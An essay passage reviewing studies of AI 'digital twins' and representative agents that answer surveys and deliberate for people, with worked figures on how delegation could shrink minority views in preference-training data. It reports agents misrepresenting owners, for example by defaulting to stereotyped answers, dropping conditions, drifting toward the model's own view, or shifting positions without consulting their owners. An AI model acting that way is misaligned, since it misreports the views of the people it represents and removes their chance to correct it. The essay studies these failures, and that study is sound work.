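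The team has since rerun the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and 150 of the survey questions, and retitled the paper *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In the new version's baseline, predicting the most common answer to each question for everybody is right 59.3 per cent of the time, while people now match their own answers 79.5 per cent of the time. On the scale used for the headline figure, a rule that ignores the person would therefore score about 75 per cent.

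The last column of the table gives a more informative measure, calculated from the published accuracies. It places each twin on a scale where 0 is the accuracy of the common-answer rule and 100 is people's own consistency.

| What the twin knew | Answers matching the person's | Progress from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everybody gets the most common answer) | 59.3% | 0 |
| A paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% | 2 |
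| Demographic details | 60.4% | 5 |
| The person's answers to other survey questions | 69.3% | 50 |
| The interview | 69.4% | 50 |
| The interview and the other survey answers | 72.8% | 67 |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100 |

An agent could match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88 per cent of the time. Two of her answers will match about 79 per cent of the time (0.88² + 0.12²), but an agent that always gave her usual answer would match her 88 per cent of the time. A very good agent could thus represent her settled view better than she does when she is distracted, though none of the twins came close to that.

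### What kind of knowledge helps

Demographic details hardly helped, which fits Ratto's finding that models given only such details did worse than a rule assigning every group the survey average. The short self-description did no better, which is discouraging for any agent that relies mainly on an "about me" box its owner filled in once.

Past answers and interviews were equally useful overall, but past answers worked better for questions about attitudes, while interviews worked better for questions about background, work, religion, class and well-being. In the 2024 version, interviews clearly outperformed a mixture of past survey answers, personality tests and economic games, so the advantage of a long interview seems to depend on the model and on which past answers the model receives.

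Park and colleagues removed questions that overlapped with the interview, so the twins could rarely copy an answer. They estimate that the transcripts contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to another four in ten. For example, if someone mentions being a full-time student, a model can guess that she has no supervisor at work.

An agent may not need two hours of conversation either. When the researchers deleted a random 80 per cent of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. They suggest that once a model has the relevant information, more detail does little to change its predictions.

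In economic games, however, where people decided how to share or invest real money, twins built from interviews and surveys predicted choices no better than twins given only demographics. What people say about themselves may be a poor guide to what they do when money is at stake. A vote on how AI should behave is more like a survey answer than an investment, so this result is less worrying for delegation.

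### The funhouse mirrors

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a much less hopeful result. The researchers used an existing set of twins, each given one person's answers to more than 500 questions, mostly from personality tests. Answering them had taken each person about two and a half hours. The researchers invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects including privacy, politics, hiring algorithms and luxury goods. In total, 1,784 people took part, and their answers were compared with their twins' on 164 outcomes.

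Accuracy was scored by how close a twin's answer came to its owner's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when its owner answers 5 is off by one-sixth of the scale and scores 0.83. On this measure, twins given 500 answers about their owner averaged 0.748, barely better than the same model given only demographics (0.746) or no information about the person (0.734). Random answers scored 0.629.

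The twins were somewhat better at telling people apart. The correlation between twins' and people's answers, calculated across people for each outcome, averaged 0.197, compared with 0.145 when using demographics only. The twins' answers therefore account for about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers, close to what Ahn and colleagues found when they gave models people's full survey records.

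Correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Suppose two people with similar demographics would rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only those demographics might answer 3 for both, while twins given more information about each person might answer 3 and 5. Both pairs are off by one point per person, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The right order isn't enough for a yes-or-no vote, because an agent also has to predict whether its owner would vote yes or no.

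Peng and colleagues describe five distortions:

- The twins were not individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, they were 0.252 away from their owners' answers on average, but only 0.175 away from the answers of the same model with no information about anybody.
- They relied on stereotypes. They were closer still, at 0.132, to twins that knew only demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* compares this to answering as an average woman instead of a particular one.
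- They represented some people better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for people with moderate politics and moderate habits of religious attendance.
- They leaned towards certain views. Twins were more likely than their owners to think that people can be trusted, and more comfortable with technology.
- They were too rational. They showed perfect knowledge on factual questions where people made mistakes, and were better at spotting the choice that served their interests.

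The first two distortions closely resemble typical-answer bias, and they persisted even though the model was given hundreds of the person's own answers. The twins' averages also differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues note that a random sample of about ten people would give a similarly accurate estimate of the mean.

The last distortion is harder to judge. Some owners might be happy for an agent to vote as they would if they had read all the briefing papers. But an organiser who wants to know what people currently think, or how much they understand, would get a misleading picture.

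### Why the two studies disagree

Park and colleagues repeated some of these tests in their revised paper. Twins given only demographics behaved as Peng and colleagues describe, agreeing with a generic model 75 per cent of the time and with the person they represented 61 per cent of the time. But twins given both the interview and the survey answers agreed with the person more often than with the generic model, 73 per cent of the time against 64 per cent. They also agreed slightly more often with the person than with a prediction from demographics.

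A better model may explain part of the difference, but probably not most of it. Peng and colleagues mainly used GPT-4.1, and when they tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, no version reached a correlation above 0.232.

The relevance of the information seems to matter more. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model on the same 500 answers and, unlike the twins, let it learn from up to 650 other people's answers to the exact question it had to predict. Its correlation was still below 0.29. So the 500 answers contained only limited information that either method could use to predict how someone would respond in the new studies. A personality test is little help in predicting whether someone would share a particular news article. In Park and colleagues' study, by contrast, the twins predicted people's answers to a survey about politics, religion, family and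 institutions from their answers to other questions in the same survey.

This explanation is plausible but not proven, since the two studies also differ in their questions and scoring. If it's right, the same agent could answer one question faithfully and give a nearly generic answer to the next, and its owner couldn't easily tell which answers were faithful.

### Would an uncommon view get through?

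Neither study reports the figure that matters most for minorities, which is how often an agent gives an uncommon answer when its owner holds that view. Overall accuracy can't replace it. Take an invented yes-or-no question on which 40 per cent of people hold the minority view, and agents that are right 73 per cent of the time, roughly the best result for the twins that Park and colleagues prompted:

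| Agents right for the majority | Agents right for the minority | Overall accuracy | Minority view's recorded share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 73% | 73% | 45% |
| 90% | 47.5% | 73% | 25% |

In the first case, the minority looks slightly bigger than it is. In the second, it loses more than a third of its share, and over half of its members have the opposite view recorded under their names.

The published results fit the second case better. Answers from Park and colleagues' best-informed prompted twins had a standard deviation 87 per cent as large as people's, up from 70 per cent for twins given only demographics. In the second case the figure would be 88 per cent, while in the first the answers would vary slightly more than people's. But 87 per cent is an average over many questions, many with more than two possible answers, and other patterns of error could produce it. The result suggests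 that well-informed agents would still shrink many minorities, though less than agents that know only demographics would.

Twins also made people's opinions look more predictable from their politics than they are. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 for the people themselves, 0.57 for twins given demographics, and 0.38 for the best-informed twins. If a conservative wants strict limits on AI companies, or a liberal wants none, an agent might shift that person's answers toward what is typical of their politics.

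Training can reduce these errors further. Park and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model, on other participants' interviews, surveys and answers to the target questions. Its accuracy rose from 69.0 to 75.2 per cent, and its answers were less distorted than those of the larger model. With the same training but only demographics, accuracy was 62.2 per cent, so the personal information still contributed more than the training did.

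### Whose agents would be least faithful?

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, tested twins differently, by checking whether surveys of twins could reproduce the results of high-quality surveys of people. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins did this poorly and were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults. The near-universal answers and exaggerated group differences that Smith describes came from these twins, although each had profile information about a real person. A profile evidently isn't enough to prevent the problems found in models given only a few demographic labels.

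A study from Brazil shows a similar political pattern. The long-term aim of *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, 2024) is a personal agent that could help each citizen take part in decisions on individual policies. The data came from a website where 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half.

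The best model was right 76.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models also tended to beat a rule that always matched left-wing voters with Lula's proposals and right-wing voters with Bolsonaro's. But all six models were less accurate for conservatives than for liberals, and for people without a college education than for those with one. The gaps remained when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, so the volunteers being mostly liberal doesn't fully explain them.

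These models had much less information about each person than a digital twin would. They were trained on other people's choices and given only a demographic description of each person, including political leaning. Some of their accuracy could come from learning which proposals nearly everybody likes. That would work for most owners but misrepresent those who dislike a popular proposal.

Better information can narrow such gaps. In Park and colleagues' study, agents' accuracy differed by 7.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups when the agents had only demographics, and by 5.2 points when they had interviews and surveys. People's own consistency over two weeks also differed by 5.2 points between ideological groups, so the remaining gap may partly reflect differences in how consistently people answer. Gaps by education and income shrank too. But the gap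 between racial groups was nearly two points wider for agents built from interviews alone than for agents given demographics.

Researchers also disagree about whether more detail makes twins lean left. DAPLab, a Columbia University lab, warns that richer descriptions of people can push simulated answers in a progressive direction. Park and colleagues found almost no lean either way in the twins they built. An agent's design may therefore matter as much as the amount of data it has, and its owner is unlikely to know how it was designed.

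### Questions that nobody has asked before

Twins look better on familiar questions. Peng and colleagues tested their twins for the default effect, people's tendency to stick with whichever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data, but did not show it in a newly designed one. A model can do well on a famous survey question partly because its training data includes how people answered it.

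Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* draws a similar distinction. Verasight, a survey company, built the strongest poll-simulating system it could and concluded that such systems can recover the overall pattern of partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions, but still fail on almost all other questions and when results are broken down by group. Verasight has a financial interest in people continuing to pay for human answers, but its conclusion fits the academic evidence.

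Many alignment questions are new in this sense. A participant in an assembly might decide whether an AI agent should tell an employer that a colleague has asked it to do something unethical. Her messages may contain nothing on the subject, and no old survey will show what people like her tend to say. Training on other participants' answers could help, but only after enough of them have answered the question themselves.

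Peng and colleagues' results are mildly encouraging, since their twins were better at telling people apart on questions about interactions with technology than on most others. They did worse on politics and on questions where one answer is more socially acceptable. But the twins were generally more accepting of hiring algorithms than their owners were, and found targeted online advertising less intrusive. An agent could correctly work out that its owner is warier of AI than her neighbour is and still record both as comfortable with it. In an alignment consultation, that error would favour the companies whose products were under discussion.

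In *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which ran the alignment assemblies, proposes a test that covers such questions. A model receives a group's demographic profile and its members' real answers to several questions, then has to predict how the group's answers to an unseen question will divide among the options. In CIP's example, the model receives young urban American women's views on emotional bonds with pets and with fictional characters, and has to predict their views on such bonds with chatbots.

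Scoring the whole distribution is a good way to catch a model that recognises only the majority. CIP announced the framework while still piloting it, and gave no results. The framework also tests knowledge of groups, not of individual owners. For personal agents, CIP has suggested a stricter standard, a "Volitional Turing Test", which an agent passes if its owner can't distinguish its choices from those she would have made herself.

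### From research twins to personal agents

Personal agents will rarely have the kind of data these twins had. Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) point out in *Synthetic Personalities* that most published twins are built either from a few demographic questions or from surveys and interviews that researchers collected for the purpose. An ordinary agent is more likely to have emails, shopping records and years of chatbot conversations. These records could reveal more than a two-hour interview, or they could reveal a lot about someone's work and almost nothing about what she thinks AI should do. They may also mix her own opinions with things she wrote for a boss or a client.

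In both of the large twin studies, the twins answered without their owners reading or correcting the answers, so the results apply to unsupervised agents. A real owner could correct a draft answer, and the agent could then use that correction when answering questions on related subjects, which seems to be the kind of information that helps most. But people who delegate a survey to save time have little reason to check it. Owners whose views are hardest to predict would have the most to correct, so a minority could have to do more work than everyone else to be counted properly.

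## What happens when agents deliberate on people's behalf?

If agents could argue for their owners as well as fill in their forms, people could take part in far more decisions than they have time for now. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 2 per cent of small investors opted in when the fund manager Vanguard ran a pilot giving them more say over how it votes their shares. Agents could also join discussions that are too technical for their owners, or that depend on information a company or government can't make public. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) gives both as reasons to try agents in AI safety policy.

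Minorities in particular might gain. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) points out that poorer people vote less, and that a group outnumbered in every district may never elect anyone. If each member had an agent that took part directly, the group's numbers would count for more.

An agent that fills in a form for its owner can misreport her views. In a discussion with other agents, it can also report an uncommon view correctly and then abandon it when the others disagree.

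### From augmented democracy to representative agents

The idea is older than today's language models. Anthis and colleagues trace it through proposals from the 2000s and on to César Hidalgo's 2019 plan for "augmented democracy", which would give every citizen a digital twin that takes part in politics for them. Hidalgo later co-wrote the Brazilian study that predicted people's choices between presidential candidates' proposals.

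The Collective Intelligence Project has since proposed "representative agents", which would model a person's immediate preferences, current goals and lasting values. In its example, a state plans to phase out petrol vehicles. Each citizen's agent receives a forecast of what the plan would cost her family and how much it would improve local air. Legislators could then see what conditions people would set for accepting the plan. The project also warns that a small misunderstanding of what a person wants can grow as agents respond to each other, and that an agent has to know when to stop and ask its owner.

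Fulay and colleagues propose trying the idea on shareholder votes. Each investor's agent would estimate the probability that the investor approves of a proposal, and the fund would add up these estimates, weighted by the size of each investment. The plan leaves open two choices that could determine what happens to a minority. The first is whether the fund rounds each estimate to a yes or no before adding them. If all investors have equal stakes and every agent estimates a 70 per cent chance of approval, rounding gives 100 per cent support, while adding the probabilities gives 70 per cent. The second is whether the fund casts all its votes with the majority or splits them in proportion. The estimated 30 per cent against the proposal affects the fund's vote only if the fund adds the unrounded probabilities and splits its votes.

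Fulay and colleagues haven't run a trial. They acknowledge that their method mostly adds up opinions without any discussion, and warn that it could reinforce majority preferences. Two of them later helped to test whether AI voting advice raised companies' value, in *The AI Proxy Advisor* (Bakker, Couvert and colleagues, 2026), but that study didn't test whether the advice matched what shareholders wanted.

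### How Anthis and colleagues' agents work

The most detailed test of agents deliberating on AI policy comes from Anthis and colleagues, a team from the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind. Their process has three steps:

1. An agent interviews the person it will represent, with an opening question and two follow-ups.
2. The agent joins a group discussion under an alias. Each agent sends one message per round.
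3. After each round, a separate agent called the Policy Writer drafts a policy, which it revises after the next round.

Giving agents equal turns and aliases could help demographic minorities, because status and gender often affect who speaks in human groups. But the agents' instructions create a risk for people with uncommon views. Although an agent may not invent opinions for its owner, it is supposed to change its position when the arguments warrant it, so the owner's view can drop out of the discussion even if the interview recorded it perfectly.

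The researchers first used language models to simulate people with invented life stories. In each of 1,000 discussions, agents wrote between three and ten rules for AI swarms, which are large groups of AI agents that work together with little human direction. The Policy Writer could end a discussion after any round from the fifth to the twentieth. Every discussion ended after five rounds because the agents already agreed.

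The policies were also much alike. Of the 1,000 policies, 916 required a human to approve some kinds of action, while only 35 protected agents that report problems and only 10 set a penalty for deliberate sabotage or false reports. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90 per cent of the time and in another group's policy 69 per cent of the time, so they would often have got that rule without being represented.

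This doesn't prove that the agents suppressed disagreement. With five people and up to ten rules, a group can often give everybody their favourite rule. Language models also played both the owners and the agents, so there may have been little disagreement to suppress.

### Which agents get their way?

To force some disagreement, Anthis and colleagues had agents divide a budget among four priorities. When the topic was AI and the economy, the priorities were growth, protection of human jobs, taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income. Across 5,947 discussions, they randomly varied the agents' instructions, speaking order and underlying models.

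An agent's influence score measures how close the final budget came to what its owner wanted. The score is 100 minus the total variation distance between the two budgets, in percentage points. Identical budgets score 100, and a final budget that moves a fifth of the money away from where the owner wanted it scores 80.

Agents had more influence if their owners told them to write longer messages, cooperate less or ask for specific numbers. Asking for exaggerated numbers worked less well than asking for the owner's real ones. Agents also had more influence when they spoke later in each round. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 was the most influential and Mistral Large the least.

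The researchers then repeated the experiment with 6,000 discussions between agents built on five of Google's Gemini models. The table shows the effect sizes from these discussions. Its first two rows extend the published averages across the full range the researchers tested.

| Change | Gain in similarity to the owner's budget |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | 3.4 points |
| Lowest cooperativeness instead of highest | 3.1 points |
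| Stating the owner's preferences as numbers | 2.5 points |
| Speaking fifth instead of first | 1.8 points |
| The most influential Gemini model instead of the least | 1.3 points |

Each of these changes has a small effect, but the benefit of taking part is also small. On average, a simulated person's budget scored 75.0 against the final budget of their own group and 68.8 against those of other groups on the same topic, a difference of 6.2 points. If the effects add up, the first four changes together make a difference of about 11 points. The gap between a well-instructed agent and a badly instructed one could then be larger than the average gain from having an agent take part.

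Someone with an uncommon view and a brief, polite agent therefore has two disadvantages. She could tell her agent to be long-winded and stubborn, but everyone else could do the same, and only one agent can speak last.

Average similarity is also a poor guide to whether a minority view survived. In an invented group, four people want to spend 10 per cent of the economy budget on basic income and 30 per cent on each of the other priorities. A fifth person wants 70 per cent for basic income and 10 per cent for each of the others. Averaging all five budgets gives basic income 22 per cent and produces an average similarity of 80.8. Ignoring the fifth person cuts basic income to 10 per cent but raises the average similarity to 88.

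The experiment wasn't designed to look for such cases. The researchers worded the priorities so that the simulated people would support all four about equally, which makes an unpopular priority unlikely.

### What 746 people thought of it

Anthis and colleagues then recruited people from Prolific, with quotas to match the US population, and analysed the responses of 746. Each person went through three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics, and then rated them.

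| Process | Who spoke for the participant | Who else was involved | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The participant | Four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent that had interviewed the participant | AI agents representing simulated people | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Nobody | One AI that had interviewed the participant and read mock interviews with four simulated people | 6.1 |

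Agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, according to the paper's headline result. That figure matches the results of a questionnaire people filled in after each process. On the ratings in the table, agents closed only about half of the gap. Agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly on fairness.

Participants generally said that their agents had represented them accurately and hadn't said things they wouldn't say. This is useful evidence that people might accept such a system, but it doesn't show that minority views survived. A person can be happy with an agent that argued well and lost, or with a budget she would have opposed after more thought. Some participants noticed a problem, and one wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled". Compared with speaking for themselves, being represented appealed more to people whose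 agents were less cooperative.

Most importantly, the study also can't show whether agents preserve disagreements between real people, because each discussion included only one real person's views. In direct discussion, that person talked with AI agents. When an agent spoke for the participant, the other agents represented simulated people. Anthis and colleagues say that their simple task makes changes in group outcomes difficult to identify. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which nobody had experienced in the study.

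### Drift towards the model's own view

Agents may agree quickly partly because they run on the same model. In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had agents with Republican and Democratic life stories debate gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They told a third agent only that it was American, and used its answers to measure the model's own leaning. As the debate went on, each agent rated how serious the problem was on a scale from 0 to 10.

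The partisans' ratings moved towards the third agent's, which didn't change. The partisans drifted in the same direction without the third agent, so they weren't simply copying it. Republican agents became more moderate even when they talked only to each other, whereas people often become more extreme in like-minded company. When the researchers retrained one model to lean Republican, the same characters' views shifted that way.

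The models were GPT-3.5 and two small open models, so the size of the drift is weak evidence about current agents. But *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pull in GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5. Each agent received a yes-or-no position on a contested question and some of the relevant facts, then discussed the question with other agents for three rounds. The agents' positions converged, and the model's original leaning still influenced where they ended up.

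Agents also lost facts that could change how someone judged an issue. When they discussed news topics and could all see each other's messages, GPT-4.1 agents lost 68 per cent of these facts, Gemini 3 agents 35 per cent and Qwen 3.5 agents 28 per cent. A fact counted as lost if no agent mentioned it in the last round, so some of the loss may only mean that agents didn't repeat themselves. Still, in the paper's example about basic income, the agents kept general claims and dropped evidence and conditions. If someone supports a policy only under certain conditions, her agent's group could keep her support and drop the conditions.

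*Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) offers another sign that agents do more than average their opinions. In the standard mathematical models of discussion, people average their opinions with those of others, so a group whose opinions start between 20 and 40 out of 100 can't end at 50. But agents from some model families ended up outside their starting range, which would happen if the model's own view also influenced them.

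Whether a minority opinion survives may depend partly on whether it matches the answer the model tends to give. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025) assigned one answer to 20 per cent of the agents in each network and the opposite answer to the rest. A minority assigned "no" survived in several of the networks, but the majority soon won over a minority assigned "yes".

### Biases that appear only in groups

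Testing each agent alone may not reveal the problem. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a simple game. Two agents at a time each picked a letter from a list, and they gained points if their letters matched. The agents remembered only their last five rounds and didn't know they belonged to a group. With most models, the whole group settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

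Some letters won much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference on their first pick. With only two letters available, agents almost always repeated a letter that had just matched and switched after a failure. But after mixed results, they treated the two letters differently. After one pair of failures, an agent chose M about 85 per cent of the time, but after the same failures with the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this grew as agents met partners who had already adopted the favoured letter.

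Choosing letters in this game is very different from representing people, because the agents had no owners and were rewarded for agreeing. Still, the result suggests that testing the fidelity of single agents could miss a bias that arises when agents interact. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) attributes biased agreement to individual bias combined with conformity, and finds that mixing different kinds of agents reduces it.

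Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose an alternative letter. Once there were enough of them, the whole group switched to that letter. Refusing to compromise can therefore protect a minority as well as help it win arguments over budgets. The same tactic would work equally well for a company that entered a few hundred agents told never to compromise.

### Habermolt, a platform with real owners

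In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) describe a public website where agents deliberate for real users. The site had 159 agents and 140 deliberations when they wrote. An agent interviews its user, keeps notes on her views, and can join new discussions without asking her. It writes an opinion for her, ranks the proposed group statements, and may add a statement of its own. A voting rule then picks the statement that does best across all the rankings.

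Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those based on an interview about the specific topic. Their average similarity was 0.745, compared with 0.649 for the interview-based opinions, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. In the most extreme discussion, where almost all the agents had substantial notes about their users, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is".

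Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive, and neither did letting users bring agents they ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models (0.747). Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions reflect the models' own views on a topic rather than the users'. That is plausible, but only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people who sit through an interview may have more distinctive views to begin with.

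Users could edit anything their agents had written, and a weekly email pointed them to the action most likely to have misrepresented them. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the platform revised an opinion. Those who complained often wanted a weaker claim or an extra consideration. One user had an agent's description of AI as "essential" infrastructure changed to "supporting". A correction updated the agent's notes for future discussions but did not change its contributions to other past discussions, so the most active agents would leave the most uncorrected errors.

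The platform also publishes a single winning statement for each discussion. Low and colleagues compared ten ways of producing one and found that statements close to everybody's views tended to be generic, while specific ones lost support. AI models did the judging, so this is weak evidence about what users would have accepted. An uncommon but precise demand does badly on such a platform even if every agent represents its user faithfully.

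### What is lost when the owner is absent

People don't always start a discussion with a settled opinion. AI Frontiers argues that political preferences form through education, discussion and debate, and that people who leave the discussion to agents miss this process. In Anthis and colleagues' study, participants' own preferred budgets changed by an average of 15.4 percentage points after they took part directly and 13.9 points after an agent took part for them.

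That small difference probably understates the loss, because participants gave feedback after each round of their agent's discussion and so had reason to follow the arguments. Someone who delegates to save time may read only the result, or nothing. If the discussion is confidential, she may not be allowed to read it, and then she can't correct her agent either.

An agent may also change its position without consulting its owner. Suppose four agents persuade a fifth to drop its owner's objection to a rule. The record then shows all five in agreement, although the owner never heard the argument that changed her agent's position. She might have found it persuasive, or she might have had an answer that never came up in her interview.

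When agents deliberate for them, people also lose the chance to be heard by one another. At an assembly, the PRISM respondent's story of a chatbot that wouldn't help rehearse coming out might move somebody who had always favoured strict guardrails. Research that Anthis and colleagues cite suggests that sharing personal experiences can change political attitudes. Among the agents they studied, it made no significant difference whether owners asked for emotional, personal appeals or for step-by-step logic. Even if an agent tells the story well and wins over the rest of the group, it has persuaded only other agents, whose owners keep their views and may never learn that anyone disagreed.

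An agent may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise take no part. The 98 per cent of eligible investors who stayed out of Vanguard's pilot didn't persuade anyone either. But when an agent replaces someone who would have taken part, that person loses a chance to persuade the others, and people with uncommon views need that chance most.

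## How much would delegated answers change what the AI learns?

In early 2026, agents probably gave at most a few per cent of the answers on the better survey platforms. At that rate, they would barely change what an AI system learns from people. If they gave half the answers, the effect could be large, although standard training would suppress many minority preferences even without them.

Researchers do not seem to have published an experiment comparing a model trained on delegated answers with one trained on the same people's own answers. A simple calculation can show roughly what to expect, but its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured, in preference data, how often agents misreport the views of minority and majority owners.

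### What the data would show

Take a yes-or-no question on which a share m of people hold the minority view. Agents answer for a share d of these people, and both sides delegate equally often. If an owner holds the minority view, her agent reports it with probability s. If an owner holds the majority view, his agent reports the minority view by mistake with probability f. The minority's share of the recorded answers is then:

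recorded share = (1 − d)m + d[sm + f(1 − m)]

The first term comes from people who answer for themselves and the second from agents. For a true minority of 20 per cent, it gives:

| Share of answers delegated | What the agents do | Recorded minority share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Always give the typical answer (s = 0, f = 0) | 19.4% |
| 50% | Always give the typical answer | 10% |
| 50% | Partly faithful (s = 0.5, f = 0.05) | 17% |

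The partly faithful agents misreport the views of half their minority owners, yet the recorded minority total falls by only three points. Errors in the other direction hide part of the loss, since 2 of every 17 recorded minority answers belong to people who hold the majority view. If f were 12.5 per cent instead of 5, the errors would cancel out and the total would be correct.

Rare views can even look more common than they are. With the same partly faithful agents, a view held by 5 per cent of people would appear to be held by 6.1 per cent, and nearly two-fifths of the answers expressing it would be given on behalf of people who don't hold it. Agents that favour typical answers would presumably make this mistake less often.

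Collecting more responses doesn't correct the error. With 1,000 responses from agents that always give the typical answer, the organiser would report a minority of 10 per cent, with a margin of error of 1.9 points. With 10,000 responses, the margin would shrink to 0.6 points around the same wrong figure. Delegation itself also narrows the margin, which would have been 2.5 points if 1,000 people had answered for themselves. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* draws a similar distinction for training, where more data can reduce the error from a limited sample but not an error built into the training objective.

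Delegated answers might even make the data look better, because recorded answers would agree more often. If 20 per cent of people hold the minority view, two people chosen at random agree 68 per cent of the time. If delegation reduces the recorded share to 10 per cent, two recorded answers agree 82 per cent of the time. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that raters disagreed 37 per cent of the time in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons, and that researchers attribute much of this to random error. A developer who saw disagreement fall could easily conclude that the annotators had become more careful.

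### Delegation or silence

So far, delegated answers have been compared with the answers people would give themselves. But some people delegate because they would otherwise not answer at all, and their silence could also shrink a minority's share of the data.

Imagine 100 people, 20 of whom hold the minority view. Now let the minority delegate more, perhaps because the form is in their second language, so that 12 of the 20 use agents but only 24 of the other 80 do. The result depends on what these 36 people would have done without an agent:

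| What the 36 people do | Recorded minority share |
|---|---|
| Answer for themselves | 20% |
| Stay silent | 12.5% |
| Use agents that always give the typical answer | 8% |
| Use partly faithful agents | 15.2% |

The first kind of agent does worse than silence, and the second does better. If agents report the minority view for 5 per cent of majority owners, they need to report it correctly for only 27.5 per cent of minority owners to improve on silence here.

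This depends on the minority delegating more than the majority. If both groups delegate equally often, silence shrinks the sample but keeps the minority's share at 20 per cent, while even partly faithful agents lower it. If the majority delegates more, silence overstates the minority's share. For example, if 30 per cent of the minority and 60 per cent of the majority delegate, the minority would make up 30.4 per cent of the answers if those people stayed silent, and 19.4 per cent if they used partly faithful agents.

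An organiser who deletes delegated answers is in effect choosing silence for those people, perhaps without knowing which side delegates more.

### From a recorded share to a trained model

A reward model trained on data with these shares scores the majority's answer above the minority's by log((1 − m)/m), where m is the recorded minority share. The gap is log 4, or about 1.4, when the share is 20 per cent, and log 9, or about 2.2, when it is 10 per cent.

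How much the gap matters depends on β, the penalty for moving the chatbot away from the model it started as. Slocum and colleagues prove that if a share p of people prefer an answer to its only rival, the ideal result of training on the scores is:

new probability ∝ old probability × p^(1/β)

This is the same kind of sharpening that could make agents favour familiar text. If β is 0.5, the power is 2, which doubles the weight of the score gap. The table shows how often the trained chatbot would give the minority's answer if it had favoured neither answer before this training.

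| Recorded minority share | Power of 1 | Power of 2 | Power of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no delegation) | 20% | 5.9% | 1 in 1 million |
| 17% (partly faithful agents) | 17% | 4.0% | 1 in 8 million |
| 10% (typical-answer agents) | 10% | 1.2% | 1 in 3.5 billion |

With a power of 2, halving the minority's recorded share makes the chatbot give the minority's answer about a fifth as often. But Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means a power of at least 10. With a power that high, the chatbot would almost never give the minority's answer, whether or not anybody delegated.

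Delegation therefore does the most damage, in percentage points, when training would otherwise preserve minority preferences. Slocum and colleagues propose a method that controls variety separately and can lower the power to 1, although they got the best results from settings between that and standard training. If a developer used the method to match people's preferences exactly, but agents had supplied the answers, the chatbot would reproduce the agents' 10 per cent.

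The result also depends on the model's earlier leaning. If the model already gave the majority's answer 70 per cent of the time, a power of 1 would turn a recorded minority share of 20 per cent into 9.7 per cent, and one of 10 per cent into 4.5 per cent. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue that this inherited leaning distorts the outcome even when the reward model represents people perfectly. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which training virtually disregards minority preferences.

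Xiao and colleagues tested two small models. Before preference training, the models' own probabilities for a pair of answers were often close to 0 or 100 per cent, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. This may be partly because longer answers are usually less probable, regardless of content. The researchers also show that, with no penalty, the chatbot would always give the answer most people preferred, even if only 51 per cent preferred it.

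### A test with disagreeing labels

Real training often stops short of the ideal endpoint described above. The closest experiment is in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* by Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026). They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, such as a more individualist and a more collectivist one. They built reward models from three sets of labels, in which 100, 75 or 55 per cent favoured the same side, and used each model to train a version of Llama 3.1.

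The reward models trained on labels with a 75 per cent majority usually scored the majority's side higher on at least 95 per cent of new questions. After the strongest training, the chatbot favoured the majority's side on 93 per cent of questions, compared with 92 per cent when the labels were unanimous and 70 per cent when the majority was 55 per cent.

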